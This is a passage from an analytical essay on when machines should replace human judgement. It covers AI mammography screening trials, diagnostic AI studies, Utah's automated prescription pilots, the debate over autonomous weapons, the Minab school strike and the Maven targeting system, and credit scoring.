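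This paired design has an advantage over MASAI's because it compares both procedures on the same women, so chance differences in who has cancer can't distort the result. But it can't count the cancers that both procedures missed until they surface as interval cancers, and even then it can't show which procedure leads to more of them, because every woman's scan went through both. If ordinary reading caught a cancer that the program had missed, the clinic would treat the woman, and nobody would learn whether her cancer would have become dangerous before her next screening.

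The radiologists also did not work as they would if the scans cleared by the program really went unread. A trial that randomly assigned some women to have their scans read by the program alone could measure their interval cancers directly, though an ethics committee might hesitate to approve it. Vara's European certificate covers use without a human reader, but ScreenPoint Medical states that neither its European certificate nor its American clearance does.

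Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, report a simulation on Norwegian tomosynthesis scans in which radiologists read only the scans that the AI rated high-risk. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

### Adding a reading in Aberdeen

An AI reading can also supplement the human ones. The GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), followed 10,889 women in and around Aberdeen. Two radiologists or other trained readers judged every scan as usual, without seeing the AI's result. When the AI flagged a woman for recall and the readers had not, their colleagues looked at her scan again.

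The AI flagged 1,345 scans for these extra looks. The reviewers recalled 55 women, and 11 had cancer, in addition to the 106 whose cancers the ordinary readings had found. So more than 99% of the AI's extra alarms led to no cancer diagnosis. The reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 848 of the scans, and three of the 11 cancers came from that group. Half a minute may be enough when the program has marked the place to look, which is more hopeful than the arithmetic of supervision suggests. Some of the 1,290 rejected alarms may also have been cancers, and three years of follow-up will show how many.

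De Vries and colleagues then simulated letting the AI replace the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a scan was normal. Combined with the extra looks, this would have cut the work by up to 31%. The simulation assumes that the first reader would judge scans just as carefully when no human colleague would check them.

### A cut-off that went out of date

Google's system has had a larger test in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), though it influenced no woman's care. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, most of them taken in 2015 and 2016. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who developed cancer within 39 months, while the first human reader had flagged 43.7%. It wrongly flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, against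 4.8% for the reader. The team included Google employees.

The AI also flagged a quarter of the scans of women who later had interval cancers. Among the flagged scans where the researchers could check the location, it had marked the exact spot of the cancer in 58%, so a safer estimate is that it detected about 15% of interval cancers. Even for those, the researchers had to assume that further tests would have confirmed the cancer years earlier.

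In a simulation with the AI as the second reader, people made 46% fewer first and second readings. But the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a human colleague had, so arbitration readings rose by 60%. Total reading time fell by 32%. Some services let radiographers do the ordinary readings but not the arbitration, so part of the time saved would be that of staff who are easier to find.

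Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to 12 screening sites in London for about two months, with the results hidden from the clinics. They had used older scans to choose the cut-off score above which the AI recommends a recall. In the first fortnight the AI recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one of the two services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the cut-off, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

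The AI could still tell scans with cancer from scans without as well as before. A standard measure of this, the chance that it gives a random scan with cancer a higher score than a random scan without, stayed at 98%. But the cut-off was based on scans about eight years old, and conditions had changed since then. In the older data, scans from a newer model of X-ray machine had already produced a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since then.

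A drift towards too many recalls is easy to see within two weeks. A drift towards too few would look like an improvement at first, because the missed cancers would appear only over the next three years. Watching the detection rate wouldn't help much, since the readers in London found only 73 cancers during the whole test. A radiologist sees every scan in MASAI's arrangement and has some chance of noticing the drift, but in AITIC's nobody looks at the scans where the mistakes would be. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research up to 2025, found accuracy so variable that it advises every new programme to test the software locally.

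### Too few radiologists, or too tired?

The main argument for these systems among the people who run screening is that there aren't enough radiologists. In November 2026, Britain began a trial called EDITH, which will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Its leaders include Fiona Gilbert and Sian Taylor-Phillips, who ran the CO-OPS trial on readers' lapses of attention. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, EDITH will test whether one specialist instead of two can read most scans, and a specialist will still see every scan. In NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, Gilbert points to a significant shortage of radiologists and growth in imaging of about 8% a year.

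The shortage argument makes a weaker claim about machines than the fatigue argument. It can hold even if the program is slightly worse than a rested radiologist, provided the program is better than a reading that comes months late or not at all. It also doesn't rely on any flaw in human judgement, so it justifies using a machine only while radiologists are scarce.

The NHS screens about 2.1 million women a year, which requires 4.2 million readings. De Vries and colleagues cite an average of 59 seconds for each. Using machines to cut human readings by 44%, as MASAI did, would save about 30,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 19 people reading for 1,600 hours each. NHS England says that the technology could free up "hundreds of radiologists and other specialists". That may be true if each of them gets back a few hours a week. The 59-second average excludes arbitration, paperwork and rest,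 but even three times the saving would amount to fewer than 60 full-time posts. If the number of scans grew by 8% a year, human readings would return to their current number in less than eight years.

Recalls take time as well. For 10,000 women, AITIC's strategy would save about 208 hours of reading and add about 70 recalls. If each recall took a specialist an hour, the extra recalls would use about a third of the time saved.

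The shortage is a good reason to drop most second readings, but a weaker reason to drop the first. If MASAI and AITIC are a fair guide, going from two readers to one for most scans saves 44% of the reading, and leaving two-thirds of scans unread saves only about 20 percentage points more. The case for machine-only reading is stronger in a region with no radiologists, where the alternative is no screening. But such a region may also lack the doctors to examine and treat the women the program flags. NDTV makes this point about India, where a suspicious result is of little use to someone who can't get follow-up tests.

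These trials hardly support the argument from fatigue. MASAI's published results don't compare scans read early and late in a session, so the extra cancers could as easily come from the program detecting what even rested radiologists miss. Dropping the second reader also removes a safeguard against a tired first one. AITIC's strategy might help radiologists stay alert by giving them more to find. Ordinary reading found about one cancer for every 160 women, while the scans left for people under the AI strategy contained about one detected cancer in every 50. But radiologists would also lose practice at recognising normal scans.

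### Diagnosis from the written record

Reading a mammogram mostly means choosing between two answers, whereas emergency doctors have to choose among hundreds of diagnoses, often with little information. A study in *Science* in April 2026, by a team based at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested OpenAI's o1-preview on real patients from the hospital's emergency department. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the researchers compared diagnoses at three points, from the patient's arrival to admission. Two senior doctors in internal medicine diagnosed the same cases, and two others graded all the answers without knowing which came from the AI, according to Fortune.

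The AI diagnosed patients more accurately than the doctors did, most clearly on arrival, when the record contained the least information. At that point it gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients, while each doctor did so for about half. OpenAI has released much stronger models since this one from 2024, so the gap has probably grown.

This result is harder to dismiss than earlier ones, such as the trial by Goh and colleagues, because the records were as untidy as real records. But the AI had only the text, as Smithsonian Magazine notes, and so did the two doctors it was compared with, who couldn't examine the patient or ask questions. Those doctors also weren't specialists in emergency medicine, whose main task when a patient arrives is to rule out whatever could kill them within hours, rather than to reach the correct final diagnosis. And since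 the AI's answers didn't affect anyone's treatment, the study doesn't show whether using them would have helped patients.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO deals with one of these gaps, because it has to gather the facts itself. Harsha Nori and colleagues described it in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game:

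1. The player gets a short description of the patient and can ask questions or order tests, each with a price.
2. A language model with access to the full case acts as gatekeeper. It reveals only what the player asks for, and invents a plausible result if the original doctors never did the test.
3. When the player commits to a diagnosis, another model compares it with the published one.

MAI-DxO has a language model play several doctors at once, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who watches the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3, it got about 80% of the cases right and spent about $2,400 per case on tests. Twenty-one practising doctors got 20% right and spent about $2,960 per case.

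The comparison is unfair to the doctors in several ways. Most were generalists, and the journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling enough to interest specialists. The doctors would normally have referred such patients to someone else or at least looked things up, but the rules barred them from using search engines and AI. Every patient in the test also has an unusual illness, whereas many patients in a real clinic have colds. A program that looks for rare diseases among them could do harm that this test cannot detect. MAI-DxO's result does weaken the old objection that machines need a person to collect the facts for them, but it provides much less evidence about whether a clinic could do without the doctor.

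### Prescriptions in Utah

In Utah's prescription trial, Doctronic's software decides renewals on its own once doctors have reviewed 250 in a class of drug. The state excluded some riskier drugs, such as those for pain and attention disorders.

The 250 reviews are a reasonable check for common mistakes but a poor one for rare mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of the doctors finding no mistakes in any review would be (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which falls below 5% only when p is above about 1.2%. Even a perfect score is therefore compatible with about one mistake in every 85 renewals. A dangerous error that happens once in 1,000 renewals would have a 78% chance of not appearing in any of the 250 reviews.

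Before the trial, Doctronic told the state that its system's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure doesn't show who was right in the four cases where they differed, or whether both were wrong in any of the others. Urgent care is also a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on the same tablets for another three months.

For renewals, John Whyte's objection that medicine depends on context has some force, because a renewal is one of the few occasions when a doctor might notice that a patient has lost weight or no longer needs the drug. But many renewals already go through with barely a glance at the file, and a person who runs out of blood pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment is worse off than one who gets them from a program. The shortage argument, which has very little to do with whether doctors are tired,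 is strongest here because the delay does harm, a doctor has already made the diagnosis, and the patient can still see a doctor later.

Utah's pilot for first acne prescriptions needs a stronger defence. No doctor has already chosen a treatment, so the software must tell acne from similar rashes and choose a drug. Most acne creams are fairly safe, but isotretinoin, a drug for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, so missing a pregnancy could do far more harm than a mistaken diagnosis. Waiting a few weeks for acne treatment is also less dangerous than running out of heart medicine, so the shortage argument is weaker here.

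In both pilots, a successful first stage can't protect patients from faults that appear later. If a pharmacy changed how it records doses after the doctors had finished their 250 reviews, the system might begin to misread them, much as Google's cut-off became unsuitable for newer scans. If 1% of renewals were wrong, doctors who kept checking 50 random renewals a week would have about a 40% chance of finding an error in any given week, and about a 90% chance within five weeks.

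## Military targeting: where the need for speed comes from

Waiting a few weeks for an acne prescription usually does a patient little harm, but a ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond to an incoming missile. If human slowness ever justifies letting a machine decide, it should do so in war. But commanders also choose how fast to fight, and a chosen pace is a weaker reason to replace human judgement than a missile about to hit.

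### Robots without fear or anger

The best-known case for letting robots choose whom to attack comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and it is based more on human misconduct than on human slowness. International humanitarian law requires soldiers to attack only military targets and forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. Arkin doubts that many soldiers can meet these standards in modern combat. He cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat civilians.

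Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, gives several reasons why robots might do better than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is certain, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It doesn't act out of anger. It can carry sensors that penetrate walls, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. A robot working alongside soldiers might also record war crimes and so discourage them.

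Arkin hopes that robots could also avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the crew reported that the airliner was diving towards the ship, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing.

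Fatigue isn't among these reasons. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, does mention it, but in pilots who fly armed drones remotely. They spend most of their time watching nothing happen, and their fatigue and errors cause many accidents. That is a reason to automate take-off, landing and the flight out, the tasks Sparrow has in mind, but it has little to do with who should choose the target.

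Arkin argues that if robots can obey the law better than soldiers do, using them saves civilian lives and may even be a moral duty. This is the Better Decision Argument applied to war. He doesn't claim that such robots exist, and his own laboratory, which had US Army funding, had tested a prototype only in simulation. He wants armies to use such robots in narrow, well-defined situations alongside human soldiers, and he supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards.

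### Is a better record enough?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens answered Arkin in *The Case Against Robotic Warfare* (2012). He agreed that if armies build such robots, they should make them behave ethically, but he denied that outperforming soldiers was a good enough reason to build them. In *Should Autonomous Robots Be Pacifists?* (2013) he went further, arguing that people will choose the robots' values and ought not to choose values that permit killing. He also offered a weaker version, under which a state could pursue automated warfare only if it had explored the alternatives and this was the most pacifist option left.

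Arkin's general reply to this kind of objection is that peace is always preferable to war, and that his argument applies only after people have failed to keep the peace. That works if robots don't affect how often people fail. But a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may attack more readily. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each war and governments fought three times as many wars, more civilians would die. Comparing robots with soldiers on the battlefield can't settle this worry, which Arkin lists among several he says he has answered in other writings.

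Sparrow begins with practical objections. A robot hunting armed men has to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, which is much easier now because machine vision has improved a great deal since 2016. Judging context is harder. In some places men carry guns as a matter of honour, an old tank may stand in a playground for children to climb on, and a soldier may be trying to surrender. The robot also has to judge whether an attack would do excessive harm, which depends on how much the target matters and whether there will be another chance to hit it.

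Even so, Sparrow thinks the case for autonomous weapons is stronger than most critics admit. Limiting the weapons to a narrow setting, such as a stretch of sea with no merchant ships, removes much of the difficulty. He doubts that using them against insurgents or infantry in cities will be ethical in the foreseeable future. But he thinks the practical objections don't rule out using them against particular kinds of target elsewhere.

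Sparrow's main objection would apply even to a robot that never hit the wrong target. Arkin counts unlawful deaths and prefers whichever fighter causes fewer. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons and attack someone only for a reason that concerns that individual. On this view, a soldier can show minimal respect for an enemy's humanity even while shooting them, but a robot can't.

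Sparrow concedes that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, as an artillery shell is, whether its use is disrespectful depends largely on convention, that is, on what people take such a killing to express. He thinks the convention is important enough to justify a ban.

Arkin, writing before Sparrow's article appeared, argues that robots have no moral agency, so they are like other weapons, and a human must always bear responsibility for their use. If Arkin is right, there is no responsibility gap, and Sparrow has to rely on the weaker, conventional version of his argument. Under that version, civilians would have to accept a higher risk of death so that enemy soldiers can be killed more respectfully. People who live near the fighting might reasonably refuse, though they might also doubt that the robots will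 be as careful as Arkin hopes.

Sparrow and Arkin disagree more about the law than about what armies should do now. Sparrow wants a prohibition. Arkin does not oppose one in principle but expects it to fail, and he notes that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139.

### A missile seconds away

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds. Nobody can study a radar picture, consult a colleague and give an order in that time, so the choice is between automatic fire and no defence. Human slowness is enough to justify replacing human judgement here, because even a perfect decision would come too late.

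People still make judgements about such a weapon, but they make them beforehand. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes automated air defences as working within narrow limits, using parameters that a human has set in advance. If the parameters are poor, these systems can kill the wrong people, as happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles from the ground.

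On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's soldiers had about one minute to decide, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The board also criticised the criteria for identifying such missiles, which covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to use. Ten days later another Patriot missile killed an American navy pilot.

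The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance in 2005. It concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, the batteries met few enemy missiles and about 41,000 allied flights. If a system mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would make about two such mistakes over that many flights. The panel recommended giving the operators more control.

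The Patriot's deadline was therefore partly real and partly a result of how people had prepared. A battery under attack can't wait, but on most days in Iraq a minute's delay would have done no harm. An automatic defence has to account for how likely an attack is, and somebody has to switch it to a more cautious setting when many friendly aircraft are flying.

These cases differ in what would happen if the decision came later. If the target is a missile in flight, the defenders die. If it is a missile launcher on a lorry that will drive off in ten minutes, the attackers lose the target, though ten minutes is enough for a person to decide with a machine's help. If it is a building that has stood for ten years, the attackers may lose the advantage of surprise, but the building will still be there.

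A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 buildings in a day needs a strike every 86 seconds. Machines make this possible, but the pace doesn't mean that machines should do the judging, because the commander could also order fewer strikes or have people check the buildings sooner. Human slowness justifies the Phalanx, but it doesn't support replacing human judgement here. At most it supports using machines to do the routine work faster, so that people have more time to judge.

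### When the enemy sets the pace

Defenders of faster weapons can reply that the enemy also sets the pace. If one side's aircraft can respond within a second, an opposing pilot who stops to think may be killed. Sparrow describes how technology has sped up combat, especially between aircraft, until victory may depend on combining information from several sources within seconds. He suggests that in future only autonomous weapons may react fast enough to survive.

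Two rival states could both end up worse off by automating. Suppose each would prefer that both keep people in control, because fast machines might start a battle by mistake. Each also fears being the slower side, so each automates regardless of what the other does. The two hiring firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model are in the same position when both adopt the shared algorithm. The deadline is real for either state acting alone, but the two created it together and could remove it by agreement.

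Sparrow therefore thinks a global treaty may be the only way to keep states from developing these weapons. Such a treaty would be hard to police, since a drone under human control may differ from an autonomous one only in its software. Each side would have to trust the other not to switch its drones to autonomous mode once a war began.

Some of the pressure to automate comes from having no person available, as in a region with no radiologists, rather than from human slowness. Remotely piloted drones depend on satellite and radio links, which an enemy can jam or destroy, and a hidden submarine can't stay in regular contact with anyone.

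The arms-race reply is strongest for direct duels between weapons and much weaker for planned attacks on fixed sites. A state that strikes first has a reason to strike quickly, since the enemy will hit back with whatever survives. Its missiles therefore need to land at nearly the same time, but people don't need to rush when checking the targets, because they can start on a list of buildings months before launch.

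### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of how it happened comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's own inquiry, who spoke to Bloomberg on condition of anonymity. It appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Another Bloomberg report, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), had covered the intelligence records in June. Together they give this sequence:

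1. American intelligence had recorded the site years earlier as part of a naval compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. Builders appear to have finished walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Staff reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database.
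3. Before the attack, staff fed the site into the Maven Smart System, still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. It emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
4. The target then went through the later stages of what the military calls the kill chain, the series of reviews between choosing a target and launching a weapon. These traditionally involve imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders.

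Palantir's Maven system combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders and helps them plan and coordinate attacks. Summers says that Maven ran Anthropic's language model Claude and helped to generate and rank targets in the Iran war. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours listing proposed targets and working out how each one served the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of this in several minutes.

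The government wanted an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says that negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before, which left only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. Officials told Bloomberg that the rush contributed to the mistake.

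The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. After a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams to reduce civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of these teams and cut their combined staff by roughly 90%. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack on Iran, went from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and officials don't know whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

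Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date information, according to the officials, who couldn't explain why. This looks like automation bias. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also say that staff who use such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't cover.

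A United Nations fact-finding mission published its own findings in September. According to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not strayed from the naval complex next door. It found no information that anyone had used the school for military purposes. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's finding that American forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered this reckless and found reasonable grounds to call it a war crime.

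The mission says that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and failed to verify it adequately. A commander can leave within the hour, so his presence would have given the strike a deadline. In Bloomberg's account, by contrast, the target was a mislabelled building, so there was no comparable reason to hurry. Both accounts could be true if the supposed commander was an additional reason to attack a site already on the list, but the published accounts don't establish whether he was.

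American officials have disputed other parts of the story. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. The Pentagon began its inquiry in March, and officials said it had been nearly complete for months. As of 21 September 2026, the Pentagon had not published the inquiry, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

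### Too little thought, or a bad record?

One reading of Minab is that people gave the target too little thought. The pace left reviewers little time for each target, the specialists in civilian harm were mostly gone, and some remaining staff relied on software for checks it didn't do. On this reading, the machines' speed caused harm even though people formally made every decision, because it let commanders order more strikes than people could examine.

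On another reading, the cause was an ordinary human record-keeping error. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected a common kind of human error in wartime. The mistake in the database was years old. Reviewers with more time but the same database might have approved the same target, and the New Indian Express reports that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage.

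The earlier strike in Kabul gives some support to this second view. Drone operators followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours before attacking it, and interpreted his ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. They had much more time per target than anyone had for Minab, but it didn't help because they had already made up their minds.

But the records also went uncorrected because of choices about time and staff. Starting in 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, American intelligence agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand outdated targets there. In the mid-2010s, some of the data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. The official database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in the changes. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said the database could not meet current needs, and its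 replacement is years behind schedule.

Protecting the school therefore required someone to compare the record with a recent picture at any point in about nine years. A person noticed the change in 2019, so human judgement worked, but the system for passing on what they saw failed. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the analysts were too tired or that a faster analyst would have done better.

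A machine check might well have caught the error. Some targeting experts hope for software that compares each target with public sources such as Google Maps and passes any mismatch to a person. To see how much checking this could save, suppose that 20 out of 1,000 records are wrong and that an analyst needs four hours to verify a record properly.

| | Records an analyst verifies | Hours of work | Wrong targets left |
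|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody verifies anything | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Analysts verify every record | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0 |
| Software flags 90% of wrong records and 5% of sound ones | 67 | 268 | 2 |

Seven analysts could verify the 67 flagged records in a week. The full 4,000 hours of checking would take 100 analysts a week, or seven analysts more than three months. So software could make careful checking possible even under a tight deadline. But two wrong targets remain, and reviewers may examine those less carefully than before because the software did not flag them.

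The military has since added checks of this kind. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many errors they miss.

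Maven still can't correct the official database, and Pentagon officials say it doesn't select or remove targets by itself. This makes it a safeguard like the one Fitts and his colleagues proposed for air traffic controllers, but theirs only had to enforce a simple rule, while Maven has to recognise a school from whatever evidence it receives. Its 150 data sources didn't save the children in Minab, because the analyst's remark was in a tool outside the official database. This weakens Arkin's claim that machines will judge better by combining more information.

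The law makes it hard for an attacker to use haste as an excuse. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Orenstein (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Fails* that failing to keep verified, up-to-date intelligence on a fixed site that the military could observe was a violation in itself, whatever happened on the day of the attack. On this view, a commander cannot lighten the duty by hurrying, even though less is feasible in five minutes than in five months.

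### Rules on human control

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets out American policy on autonomous weapons. The revised version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include supervised systems that defend crewed ships and staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, where the attack itself limits the time to respond.

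The directive covers weapons that select and attack targets, so it has little bearing on software such as Maven, which helps people draw up target lists. A commander can comply with the directive and still approve 1,000 targets in a few days.

In November 2026 President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but didn't say what these would be. The Chinese government spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders want humans always to have a part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government had put this in a written statement.

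Even if it were put in writing, Bessent's wording would have allowed the Minab strike, because human commanders had the final decision. Summers proposes that allied governments agree now which judgements must remain human, and then use the same technology to improve oversight. He points out that British targeting doctrine already separates two of those judgements. A legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should.

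Neither adviser can do much about a school that the database lists as a naval base. To catch that error, somebody has to check the intelligence itself. American doctrine has a procedure for this, called target vetting, in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it on the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable", but the doctrine that Bloomberg reviewed in June describes it as optional.

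## Credit: accuracy, discretion and the duty to give reasons

Few kinds of judgement suit mechanical prediction better than lending. Lenders handle thousands of similar cases and mostly agree about what counts as success. The school in Minab stayed in the database as a naval base for years because nothing forced anyone to correct the record. Lenders find out about their mistakes much sooner, because they see whether borrowers repay.

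### How a lender decides

A lender estimates the chance that an applicant will default, which means failing to repay. It then weighs the gain from a loan that goes well against the loss on one that doesn't:

expected profit = (1 − p) × gain − p × loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that a £1,000 loan earns £150 if the borrower repays and loses £600 if the borrower defaults. The expected profit is zero when the chance of default is 150 ÷ 750, or 20%, so the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above that cut-off. Charging more raises the cut-off. If a good loan earns £200, the lender can accept risks of up to 25%, although the higher price also makes the loan harder to repay and may lead safer applicants to borrow elsewhere.

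Many lenders have used a formula for decades to estimate the risk that a borrower will default. A loan officer, also called an underwriter, may then make exceptions, such as approving someone just above the cut-off or offering a lower rate. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009) report in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* that a large American car-finance company's profit rose by roughly $1,000 a loan when it adopted credit scoring. About half of the gain came from screening out risky borrowers and half from offering safer ones more generous loans.

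### The applicants nobody learns about

The repayment record has a large gap because lenders do not learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how big the gap can be at LendingClub, an American online lender. LendingClub received 390,644 applications in 2012, made 53,367 loans and refused the rest. About 16% of the borrowers defaulted. If LendingClub had lent to every applicant, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone it refused had repaid, to 89%, if none of them had. It would probably have been well above 16%. But LendingClub lent to none of the 180,903 applicants with credit scores below 660, so its data can't show how many of them were good risks.

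A model trained on approved loans can draw the wrong conclusion from past officers' choices. Suppose officers refused almost everyone without a credit history, except a few people whose employers they knew, and those few repaid. The model would treat having no history as safe and start approving applicants with no history whose employers the officers didn't know. Tests on past loans wouldn't reveal the error, because those loans include no such applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants misrepresents its accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

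Statisticians have a method for filling the gap, but it needs a fact that predicts repayment and that the lender ignored when choosing whom to approve. Lenders normally use any fact that predicts repayment. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger dataset, and found that neither contained a usable fact of the kind the method needs.

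The lender could instead lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. In the invented example, if 30% of them would default, the lender would lose an average of £75 per loan (0.7 × £150 − 0.3 × £600). A trial of 400 loans would cost £30,000 and measure their default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points. A large bank could easily afford that, but about 120 people would end up with a debt they couldn't repay.

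### People against the machine

The same gap makes it hard to compare officers with a model, because nobody knows how loans to the people the officers refused would have turned out. One of America's ten largest car lenders avoided much of this problem. From 2013 it randomly assigned half of its applications to a program that could decide by itself and the rest to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed the results in *Rise of the Machines*. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

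The machine's loans earned about 29.1% on the money invested, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans. Borrowers were 1.6 percentage points less likely to default on the machine's loans, although its interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

Part of the human shortfall came from a conflict of interest. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who offers a low rate is more likely to win. This lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers' loans above 125% of the car's value. Its underwriters approved unusually many loans just below that limit, to riskier borrowers and at lower rates than the machine offered. Within three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters' loans.

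An underwriter who stretches a rule to win business isn't slow or tired, and the lender might have fixed the problem by changing the rule or the underwriters' incentives. But in the version published in 2025, Jansen and colleagues also report that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans and worse on complex ones. That fits the older finding that people are bad at weighing many facts at once, which better incentives wouldn't change.

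The experiment measured the benefit to the lender. Some of the extra profit was interest that borrowers would not have paid the lender if a human had underwritten the loan. Also, 93% of the applications didn't become loans, either because the lender refused them or because a rival made the loan instead, and the study can't show how those applicants would have done.

### What officers add and what they spoil

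A lender can use both the program and the officer. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the effect of letting people adjust a machine's advice. They studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay later, which is a form of lending. All of them used a scoring company that recommended how much credit to give each customer. A randomly chosen half received an on-screen slider for changing the recommendation.

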